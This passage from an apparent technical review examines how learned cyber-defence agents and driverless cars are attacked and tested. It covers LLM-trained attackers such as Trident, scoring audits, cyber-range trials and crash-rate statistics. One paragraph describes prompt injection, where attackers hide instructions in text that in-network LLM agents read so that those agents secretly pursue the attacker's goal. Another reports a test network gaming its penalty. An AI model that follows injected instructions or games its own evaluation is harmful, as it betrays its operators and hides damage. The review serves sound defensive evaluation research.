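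On *CyGym*, the selective method also reached a lower ε than the competing methods at the smallest simulation budget. But that test used a fixed pool of six attackers and six defenders, and ε compared only those policies. A defender could have an ε of zero within the pool and still lose badly to a seventh attacker. Because ε measures only how well the method solved this small game, a security claim also needs a search for attackers outside the pool.

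### A language model trained to attack

Masukawa and colleagues carried out such a search in August 2026. Their system, Trident, trains a language model to attack defenders that have finished training, inside CAGE 4 and a second simulator, CyberWheel. Trident has three parts, each a language model. One condenses the logs of earlier attacks, one plans a strategy, and one turns the plan into a program that controls the simulated attacker.

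Training changed only the planner, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each set of logs, the planner produced eight plans and the simulator ran them. Training then made the plans that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender while keeping the defenders frozen. They penalised an attacker if its program tried to read information that a real intruder would not have.

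Four CAGE 4 defenders were tested over 500 runs of 500 steps, and the experiment was repeated three times. The graph-based defender represents the network as a map of linked computers. The hierarchical defenders divide the job into subtasks, and the decentralised defender trains each agent on its own observations.

| Defender | Score against the script | Score against Trident | Extra points lost | Change |
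|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| Hierarchical (HMARL3) | −133 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| Hierarchical (HMARL4) | −941 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| Decentralised | −171 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |

The average change was 628%. In CyberWheel, the defender's reward fell from 4,575 to 36, a loss of more than 99%.

### What a 628% change means

These percentages can exceed 100% because they measure growth in a penalty, which has no upper limit. A 100% change means that the penalty doubled, and a 628% change means that it became about seven times as large. A penalty seven times as large does not mean that the attacker took over seven times as many computers or was seven times as likely to succeed.

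The percentage also depends heavily on the starting score. HMARL4 lost almost twice as many points as HMARL3, but its percentage is only about a quarter as large because it started with a much worse score. Averaging the four percentages gives 628%, whereas the average penalty rose by 376%, from 362 to 1,723. Both figures are correct. Points lost are a better guide to which defender's performance fell most, and all four clearly did much worse.

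The points measure disruption to staff. Castro and colleagues criticise this scoring because many real intruders take control of computers without interrupting anyone's work. A thief who quietly copied a database might not lose the defenders any points. Each network's score with no defender would also help, because it would show whether the defenders were still doing any good under attack.

In CyberWheel, the defender earns its reward by luring the attacker to decoys, so the 99% loss of reward shows that the lures stopped working, not that the attacker disrupted 99% of the servers. By default, the simulator rewards both sides when the attacker hits a decoy. Without an added penalty, Trident learned to attack decoys repeatedly, and both players' rewards rose.

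Trident's results also show that a test depends heavily on its attacker. Masukawa and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learning attackers for 4 million simulator steps each. These worsened the CAGE 4 scores by only 36% on average, and they did less damage to HMARL4 than the script did, leaving it with a score of −315. A developer who had used only these attackers might have concluded that HMARL4 was robust. In CyberWheel, however, the ordinary attacker did slightly better than Trident and lowered the defender's reward to −66, so a language model was not necessary there.

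### Retraining the defenders

Trident covers the first half of the test procedure described earlier, which is to freeze the policy and attack it. Masukawa and colleagues did not retrain the defenders, but they propose doing so as future work and have released the attack logs and simulator servers it would need. Cadet and colleagues trained against a pool of scripted attackers but tested only against new settings of the same scripts. The double-oracle studies tested their defenders mainly against simple baselines or opponents from the pools used in training. None of these studies retrained a defender against a language-model attacker and then tested it against newly trained ones.

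Results from other fields suggest that the second attack could succeed or fail. New adversaries beat the retrained Go programs but had much less success against Kuutti and colleagues' car and Shi and colleagues' robot. A network attacker does not face the physical limits that helped the car and the robot, so the Go result is the more worrying one for cyber defence.

A convincing study would use at least as much computing power for the second attack as for the first. It would also report how much the retrained defender disrupted staff when nobody was attacking.

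### Language models as defenders

A language model can also act as the defender. Castro and colleagues gave a model written summaries of the alerts in CAGE 4 and asked it to choose an action and explain its choice. The model needed no training in the simulator, and an operator could change its strategy by rewriting its instructions.

Teams of five language-model agents scored an average of −2,547 against a range of scripted attackers, compared with −493 for a team trained by reinforcement learning. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language-model teams did worse than no defence. They also took 78 minutes to complete a test that the trained team finished in 45 seconds.

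The comparison favoured the trained team, which had practised on this scoring system, whereas the language models' instructions described a real network and left out the scoring. The language-model agents mostly set up decoys and examined computers, and avoided restoring them. Some of their errors were misunderstandings, such as attributing a warning to the wrong agent. In an early version, the model interpreted "remove" as disconnecting a computer instead of erasing malicious processes.

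Each result comes from just two runs, and the main comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even in 2025. Far more capable models are now available, so the scores are weak evidence of what a language-model defender could achieve today. A language model may still be too slow if the attacker acts within seconds. A fast trained policy could reasonably contain the intrusion while a language model investigates it and explains the evidence to staff. Castro and colleagues combined one language-model agent with four trained ones, but all their attackers were scripts, so the experiment does not show how any of these teams would cope with an attacker that adapts.

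### How AI attackers change the threat model

The illustrative threat model for a network defender assumed a skilled human attacker who could watch the product react. Trident shows that a small, freely available model can do much of the adapting instead, at least in a simulator. Training and the supporting models ran on three high-end graphics processors, which a criminal group could rent.

The attacker still needs somewhere private to practise, since Trident's stated settings imply roughly 2,400 attempts against each CAGE 4 defender. A threat model should state whether the attacker has a copy of the defender, how closely its practice network resembles the real one, and how much computing power it can use.

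A safety claim also needs to specify how many unknown flaws the attacker can exploit. Masukawa and colleagues point to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *CyGym* gives its attacker only one such exploit and assumes that the defender knows the range of possibilities it came from. When the number of flaws grew with that range, the attacker took over more devices, even though the defender responded more often. A defender tested against one unknown exploit may not cope with an attacker that keeps finding more.

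Attackers can also target AI agents inside the network. Lanier and colleagues built a second game in which every computer runs a language-model agent, and the attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An agent that follows these instructions may pursue the attacker's goal while still finishing its ordinary work. A score based on interruptions to that work, as in CAGE 4, could stay near zero throughout a successful attack. A language-model defender that reads logs or messages written partly by the attacker could be manipulated in the same way.

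## Cyber defence: from simulator scores to working networks

A defender's score in a simulator depends on the scoring rules, chance and the choice of attacker, as well as on how well the defender protects the network. Even a good score doesn't show whether the defender would cope with real alerts, users and delays.

### What a CAGE 4 score contains

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the CAGE 4 simulator and two defenders that researchers often use for comparison, the graph-based KEEP and the hierarchical H-MARL Expert. Trident attacked versions of both. Rice et al. ran each defender for 100 episodes against the standard scripted attacker and got scores close to the published ones.

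Part of each defender's loss comes from a one-point penalty for every order to restore a computer. The challenge's published reward tables do not list this penalty.

| Points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for restoring computers | 77 | 37 |
| Everything else | 110 | 99 |
| Total | 187 | 136 |

The penalty for restoring computers makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. It accounts for about 40 points of the 51-point gap between them, so most of H-MARL's lead comes from restoring fewer computers. That may help staff, but it does not mean that H-MARL is much better at stopping the attacker.

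The simulator can also deduct points for restores that never happen. Restoring takes five steps, and the simulator ignores any other order the agent receives in that time, without reporting an error. If the ignored order was a restore, the team still loses a point. KEEP and H-MARL avoid this by checking whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell from −136 to −282, although its agents carried out exactly the same actions.

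The measured accuracy of KEEP's restores also depends on how a correct restore is defined. The attacker was present on 45.6% of the computers that KEEP restored, according to the simulator's true state just before each restore finished. Counting a restore as correct whenever the computer has produced an alert since its last clean-up raises the figure for the same restores to 71.6%.

### How much is chance

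KEEP's policy gives each possible action a probability and then draws one at random. The challenge's test script fixes the random numbers used to simulate the network but not those used for the policy's draws, so the same defender gets a different score each time the script runs. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variance (a measure of spread) in score between KEEP's episodes to the policy's draws and their knock-on effects.

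The standard error of an average over n episodes is

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of single episodes. For KEEP, s is about 63 points, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 6.3. Two defenders with that much spread would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are less than 5 points apart.

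Scores also vary between training runs. The auditors repaired faults in KEEP's training program and used it to train three new policies, which scored −190, −219 and −317. The best matched the released version of KEEP, and the worst lost two-thirds more points. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may reflect how quickly each one learned. A buyer needs test results for the particular policy on offer, and a researcher who claims that a training method works needs results from several training runs.

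### An attacker intent on damage

The standard attacker spends much of its time exploring. The auditors wrote a more destructive version called Wrecker, which takes control of computers sooner, returns more often to those it already controls, and spends most of its time there disrupting services. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Restoring accounts for less than 7% of these larger losses, so nearly all of the increase comes from disruption. An undefended network loses 6,593 points even to the standard attacker, so both defenders were probably still preventing a lot of damage.

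The auditors set Wrecker's probabilities by hand and did not train it against either defender. H-MARL still lost about as many points to Wrecker (843) as to Trident's trained attacker (850). But a retrained version of KEEP lost 2,084 points to Trident, so Wrecker is not the worst case.

They also continued training KEEP against Wrecker in three separate runs, which reduced its average loss to Wrecker by 26, 72 and 109 points, or at most a tenth. When KEEP trained against a milder version of Wrecker, it became better at resisting that attacker in one run and worse in two. The experiment was designed to measure variation between runs, not to build the best possible defence, so it is only weak evidence against adversarial training. But it does show that even the first link in the safety claim, that a policy withstands the adversary it trained against, cannot be assumed.

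Rice and colleagues ask researchers who publish a CAGE 4 score to report the exact policy, how they sampled its actions, what they counted, which attacker they used and the number of restores. None of the five published comparison tables they examined contained enough of this information to make its scores comparable.

### Eleven recurring pitfalls

Similar problems occur across security research. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

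| Pitfall | Present in full | Present in part |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description of the task | 6% | 53% |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 26% | 9% |
| Hidden information ignored | 30% | 30% |
| Training settings not reported | 32% | 36% |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 58% | 9% |
| No evidence that training had settled | 42% | 29% |
| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 12% | 32% |
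| Gains may come from the set-up, not the policy | 23% | 27% |
| Oversimplified test environment | 18% | 23% |
| Assumptions that would fail in practice | 15% | 14% |
| Changing conditions or attackers not handled | 35% | 20% |

The average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper includes partial cases, and it falls to about three if only pitfalls present in full are counted. Only seven of the 66 papers were about autonomous network defence, and the review left out multi-agent systems such as the teams in CAGE 4. The figures therefore describe reinforcement learning for security in general and are not a reliable estimate for network defenders.

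The reviewers also ran experiments in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the earlier CAGE 2 challenge with 13 computers. In one, they changed only who moved first in each step. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The score of a defender trained to move second fell much less when the order was switched, from −15.8 to −21.0. Attackers and defenders don't take turns on a real network, so relying on moving first would not help a defender there.

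Another experiment varied the attacker. One attacker heads straight for the critical server, and the other tries to take over the whole network on the way.

| Trained against | Score against direct attacker | Score against wandering attacker | Score against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

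Training against both attackers avoided the worst result in the table but was not a clear success. The defender trained only against the wandering attacker had almost the same worst score, and the one trained only against the direct attacker did about as well on the even mixture.

### A trial on 37 virtual machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, tested learned defenders on something closer to a working network. It used a cyber range, which is a network of virtual machines built for security exercises. The range had 37 machines running Windows or Linux, including file, mail and payroll servers. The comparable earlier studies the researchers found had used fewer than ten machines.

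In each episode, an automated attack tool called Lore had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. It ran in either a guided configuration, which took the fastest route to the payroll server, or an exploratory one, which chose targets more randomly. In some episodes, simulated staff also sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

Every 30 seconds, the defender checked for new alerts and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers compared four automated options over 134 episodes:

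- a hand-written policy that acted on every alert it could;
- a policy trained in a simulator with accurate alerts;
- a policy trained in the same simulator with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones;
- doing nothing.

Five people with log analysis experience also did the job once each, three against the guided attack and two against the exploratory one. They used a standard alert dashboard and could take the same two actions.

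The costs below combine the harm done by the attacker with the disruption caused by the defence, so lower is better.

| Defender | Exploratory attack, no staff | Exploratory attack, with staff | Guided attack, no staff | Guided attack, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,020 | 10,875 | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written policy | 11,586 | 12,157 | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | 12,422 | 14,270 | 6,307 | 13,205 |
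| Trained with noisy alerts | 7,779 | 8,597 | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| People | Not tested | 2,875 | Not tested | 2,956 |

The policy trained with noisy alerts beat the hand-written policy in all four settings, but the one trained with accurate alerts did worse than the hand-written policy in all four, so the result doesn't support learned policies in general. Against the exploratory attack, the winning policy's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 5,000 and only about eight episodes per setting, so its lead is less certain there than against the guided attack.

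The human defenders had by far the lowest cost against the exploratory attack. Against the guided attack, they did about as well as doing nothing, and doing nothing beat every automated defender. They let the guided attacker do more harm than the hand-written policy did (2,141 compared with 1,479), but their defensive actions cost only 815, compared with 8,046 for the policy.

That difference comes mainly from false alarms, which the trial's scoring rules penalised heavily. In each 30-second step, defenders lost 7 points for an office computer the attacker controlled and 5 for one they had shut down. They had no command to turn a machine back on, so shutting down one healthy computer ten minutes into an episode lost them about 1,100 points by the end. Three such mistakes would exceed the people's average total. With only five people and one attempt each, the trial cannot measure the human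 advantage precisely, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

Lore chooses its actions using learned models and hand-written rules, so it can respond to what it finds on the network. But Nyberg and colleagues used two preset configurations and do not report training or adjusting it against any of the defenders. The trial is good evidence of how the defenders perform in realistic conditions, though it does not test them against an adversary that adapts to them.

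In some early rounds, a fault left Lore almost harmless, and the researchers wrongly credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those from taking no defensive action. From then on, they started each day by running Lore without a defender to check that its attacks worked.

### What makes transfer hard

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain why skill in a simulator often fails to transfer to real networks. It divides the sim-to-real gap into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap covers differences between the simulated and real network, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap, which would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly, covers how designers turn the job of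 defending it into observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

Alerts belong mainly to the second. Many simulators give the defender information that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a reliable list of compromised computers. In the Swedish trial, the defender received false reports of each type of attack activity it monitored in 1.7% of time steps without simulated staff and 3.3% with them. The higher rate amounts to about eight false reports per type of activity in two hours. Training with 1% false alerts still helped a great deal, although the rates in the trial were higher.

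Networks also change, and many policies take a fixed-length list of inputs, so adding a computer means retraining them. The Swedish policies instead received a variable-size set of facts about machines and the connections between them. Removing up to three machines had no significant effect on the penalties they incurred. This result is encouraging, but the test was mild because none of the three machines was on the guided attacker's route.

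Adding simulated staff raised the cost of defending against the guided attack by about 80% for the policy trained with noisy alerts and 100% for the hand-written one. Most of the increase came from the defenders' responses to false alarms. In an early version of the trial, the staff also switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers removed that ability, although real employees might well turn machines back on too.

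Delays and failed commands also cause problems. The Swedish policies relied on every command working, but some failed, for example because a message queue was full. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulators in which actions take different lengths of time, overlap and sometimes fail. They also advise against making the attacker and defender take turns unless the real problem has a natural order, and the MiniCAGE result supports this advice.

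Even moving a policy between simulators can be difficult. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) studied attackers, not defenders. They found that one policy won 99.1% of the time in its own simulator but 47.4% in another, after they translated its inputs and actions.

### Choosing the reward

A defender can also transfer badly because its reward represents the wrong priorities. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the CAGE 2 reward for each step as

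r = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10i

where h is the number of ordinary computers the attacker controls and s the number of servers. If the defender restores a machine, b is 1, and if the attacker disrupts a service, i is 1. Otherwise they are 0. One restore therefore costs as much as leaving an ordinary computer compromised for ten steps. That may suit one organisation and be badly wrong for another whose office computers hold medical records.

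*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested simpler rewards in two simulators, with 25 training runs for each. In MiniCAGE, one of these rewards gave the defender a point for every step in which no computer was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the office part of the network. It did not penalise restoring machines, yet defenders trained with it restored them less often than those trained with the standard reward.

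| Result in MiniCAGE | Simple reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised computers | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same, in the worst 5% of tests | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Times per episode that the attacker gained high-level access in the business part of the network | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Disruptions of the critical server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards by default. In the first simulator, defenders trained with simple rewards kept the attacker out of more of the network on average than those trained with the standard reward. But the critical server suffered about nine times as many disruptions, and the worst-case results were worse. An organisation that cares most about that server should prefer the standard reward in this setting. In the second simulator, simple rewards gave better average and worst-case results, but every type of defender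 did worse when the order of moves was random.

Priorities can also change during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues adjust a trained defender without retraining it by blending its action probabilities with those of a second policy that represents the operator's priorities:

π = (1 − α)π_trained + απ_priorities

Raising α gives the operator's priorities more weight, which would let staff, for instance, put confidentiality ahead of availability when an intruder reaches a database. The approach was tested on simulated networks of 16 to 61 computers. However, each value of α produces a different policy, so a test at one value does not show how the defender would behave at another.

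### Whether anyone uses learned defenders

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues wrote that they knew of no defender in production that had learned its response policy by reinforcement learning. Many organisations automate their responses with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a computer when a known warning sign appears. A product that detects attacks with machine learning but responds with a playbook would not be a counterexample.

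A programme at Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, trained a defender in a simulator and moved it to a test system that included physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues say this had some success after significant engineering effort.

The first organisations to use a learned defender would probably want people to supervise it, but the CAGE 4 audit shows that a supervisor's orders can fail to take effect. The auditors wrote a simple supervising program that always knew which computers Wrecker controlled and ordered the defender's agents to restore them. Because the simulator ignores orders to busy agents, only 60.5% of the orders took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL. When the program waited until each agent was free, about 99% took effect, and the share of Wrecker's extra damage that the program prevented rose from 49% to 67% for KEEP and from 14% to 59% for H-MARL. Human supervisors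 would know less than this program, and they would need a console showing whether each agent was busy and whether it had carried out their last order.

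## Estimating how often a system will fail in use

Scores like those in CAGE 4 can rank policies, but an organisation deciding whether to use a policy needs to know how often it will do harm. The worst harms are rare, so a test can easily end before one happens.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

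(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A merging car that completed 400 runs without a crash could therefore have a crash rate as high as 0.75%. Very small samples need the full equation, which gives a possible failure rate of up to 45% for the four-legged robot that stepped down 16 centimetres in all five attempts.

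For road deaths, each mile can count as a trial. Showing that a car is involved in at most one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles of driving without a death. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise from 300 million miles to about 470 million.

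Estimating a failure rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate within a relative margin of δ at 95% confidence, a tester has to observe about (1.96/δ)² failures. A 20% margin therefore requires observing 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

These calculations assume that the trials resemble future use and that the system stays the same, so a software update or a move to a snowy city weakens the evidence. A perfect score on the 98 adversarial driving scenes described earlier would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3% in such scenes. Running each scene ten times would provide less evidence than 980 independent trials.

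*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car before it starts driving. Nobody would build one without precautions that justify some confidence in it. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it is 10. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to 0.6%. The zero-failure bound alone would only exclude rates above 10 per 100 million miles. The stronger conclusion depends on how good the engineers' reasons were for the original 90%.

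### Making rare crashes common

Simulation is cheaper than driving, but estimating the probability of a rare event still takes many runs. If each simulated run has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, estimating that probability to within 30% at 95% confidence requires about 43 crashes, and so about 43 million runs.

Importance sampling changes the simulated traffic so that crashes happen more often, then corrects for the change. Each run receives a weight,

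w = P(run) / q(run)

where P is the run's probability in natural traffic and q is its probability in the test traffic. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs.

If the test traffic causes the crash in 1% of runs and every crash has the same weight, that weight is 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001. If 42 out of 4,200 runs end in a crash, the estimate is 42 × 0.0001 / 4,200, or one in a million. The margin is about 30%, as before, but the test needed about a ten-thousandth as many runs.

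Real savings are usually smaller because the weights vary. Suppose half of natural crashes come from cut-ins and half from drivers running red lights, but the test traffic causes a cut-in crash in 1% of runs and a red-light crash in only one run in 100,000. A tester who stops after 4,200 runs has a 96% chance of never seeing a red-light crash, and will then probably report about half the true rate. The calculated margin will be misleadingly narrow, because every crash in the sample has the same small weight. A reliable 30% margin would take about 1.1 million runs.

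The method is unbiased only if q is above zero for every run that could happen naturally and end in a crash. If the test traffic can never produce a certain kind of crash, adding more runs will not correct the estimate.

### Training traffic to test a car

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes an influential way of designing such traffic. The researchers trained a neural network to control the vehicles around the car under test. Most of the time, these vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. When a crash becomes possible, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a dangerous move. The researchers also need that probability to calculate the run's weight.

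Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the similar task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost nothing that happens in normal traffic affects whether there is a crash. Dense reinforcement learning trains the network only on moments when another vehicle's move could matter, deleting the others and joining up those that remain. This removed 99.78% of the time steps from short drives on a simulated two-lane motorway.

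For the testing task, the network receives a penalty after each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. This encourages traffic in which the crashes most likely in natural driving happen often and have small weights. But a network that gathers its own training data can also reduce its penalties by never causing the crashes it handles badly. When Feng and colleagues let the network gather its own data, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

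The table compares the number of runs needed for a 30% margin at 90% confidence.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 |
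| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 |

In the first test, the trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs, compared with about one in 6 million in natural traffic. If all crashes had carried the same weight, roughly 9,300 runs would have been enough. The method needed about ten times as many, which gives an idea of how many extra runs uneven weights require in practice.

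The track tests used a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, in virtual traffic. The car received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests covered its decisions and physical handling but not its ability to detect traffic. Feng and colleagues also simplified the traffic model for these tests, because even the accelerated method would otherwise have needed around 10,000 laps. The speed-up of 100,000 times or more is therefore not directly comparable with the simulated results.

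Members of the same group have since developed the method into a proposal for independent safety testing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine a crash-rate estimate with a driving test of basic skills. To make simulated drivers crash as often as real ones, they gave each a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjusted the chances of different errors to match real crash records.

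*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. A recent version of Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the simulated drivers. It passed 6 of the 14 skill tests and hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

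A driver that crashes this often hardly needs an accelerated test, because about 14,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have measured its crash rate to within 30%. The method is more valuable for a car that drives about as well as a person, which would need around 14 million miles.

### When nobody knows the natural frequency

The numerator of every weight is a natural probability, so an error in that probability carries through to the result. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be a third of the true rate, and more runs will not reveal the error. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists unrealistic behaviour and unrealistic frequencies among the weaknesses of existing crash simulations. Matching the total number of human crashes, as Liu and colleagues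 did, is a useful check, but it does not show that the simulated drivers respond to a driverless car as real drivers would.

Sometimes engineers know the natural frequency exactly, as with AI models that supply the probability of every random choice they make. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such models would produce rare outputs by chance. In the settings that were easiest to check, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. A similar method might help with a network defender such as KEEP, which also draws its actions at random.

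Strategic attacks have no such frequency. The man in Denver trapped or egged driverless taxis about 30 times, but that count covers only one person over a few months. He could stop, or many people could copy him after seeing a video of his method. Traffic records cannot be used to estimate P for behaviour that changes in response to the policy being tested.

Averaging over possible attacks doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker will choose whichever works best. Zero-failure bounds have the same limitation. If one fixed adversary fails in 300 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 1%, but that bound doesn't apply to a newly trained adversary. Before anyone discovered the cyclic attack, KataGo's record against human players would have given a very low upper bound on its failure rate.

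Engineers can still estimate how often a machine fails once a particular attack has begun. They should report that figure for the strongest attack they have found, then combine it with a range of assumed attack rates. The assumed rate affects only part of a driverless car's total risk, since most crashes happen without an attacker. But attackers cause nearly all of the harm that a network defender is meant to prevent, so a single figure for its failure rate in use would be mostly guesswork.

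### What Waymo's road miles establish

The largest public record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash data and compares it with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
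| Crash in which an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row is based on roughly 180 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. The human figure is adjusted upward because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

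Waymo's driving record provides less evidence about deaths. Its total mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a car with no fatal crashes would need, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatalities.

The comparison depends on choosing the right human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers' injury-crash rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would have been misleading. The company adjusts for where its cars drive within each city but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The figures cover only surface streets, so they exclude the freeway driving that California stopped in November.

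The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, obtained similar results from an earlier and smaller sample. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The other companies in the study did not disclose their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

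The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones. This is some evidence against a common worry about over-cautious cars, since a car that often brakes without good reason should be hit from behind more often.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's whole service has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of streets. They do not show how much of the improvement, if any, comes from adversarial training. The service also depends on its sensors, maps and remote staff, and its driving is never impaired by alcohol. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai calls using several types of sensor indispensable. The crash data pool many versions of the software and include no comparison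 group with the same equipment but different training.

A low injury rate doesn't measure resistance to attack either. An attack that surrounds a taxi with cones and strands its passenger for an hour adds nothing to the injury count. The record also reflects only the attacks people have tried, and nobody knows how many there were or how skilled the attackers were.

To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a company could randomly assign two versions of its policy to identical cars. If the training cut injury crashes by 10%, from 0.67 to 0.60 per million miles, each version would need about 2.2 billion miles of driving, or eight times Waymo's entire record, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulation is the only practical way to measure an effect that small before deploying the policy, although its results depend on the traffic model.

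### When adversarial training does more good than harm

Because adversarial training can make ordinary operation slightly worse, whether it is worthwhile depends on the share of runs that someone attacks, a. Suppose that the training cuts the average harm in an attacked run from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises the harm in an ordinary run from 0.00010 to 0.00012. The benefit outweighs the loss when

0.4a > 0.00002(1 − a)

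or when a is more than about one in 20,000. The table shows the effect over a million runs.

| Share of runs attacked | Harm prevented in attacks | Extra harm in ordinary runs | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 20 | 16 more |
| 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 20 | No change |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 380 fewer |

The benefit under attack is much easier to measure than the loss in ordinary runs. If each unit of harm is one crash, about 17 attacked runs with each policy would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% crash rate from a 10% one. Distinguishing a crash rate of 0.00010 from one of 0.00012 would take more than 4 million ordinary runs with each policy. Importance sampling is particularly useful for measuring the loss, because engineers can estimate how often different situations occur in ordinary traffic.

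The threshold also depends on the strength of the test adversary and the severity of each kind of failure. If a newly trained adversary raises the harm under attack from 0.1 to 0.45, the training prevents only 0.05 per attacked run and is justified only if attackers target more than one run in 2,500. If attacks mostly strand passengers while ordinary failures injure people, and an injury counts as ten times worse, the original threshold rises from one run in 20,000 to one in 2,000.

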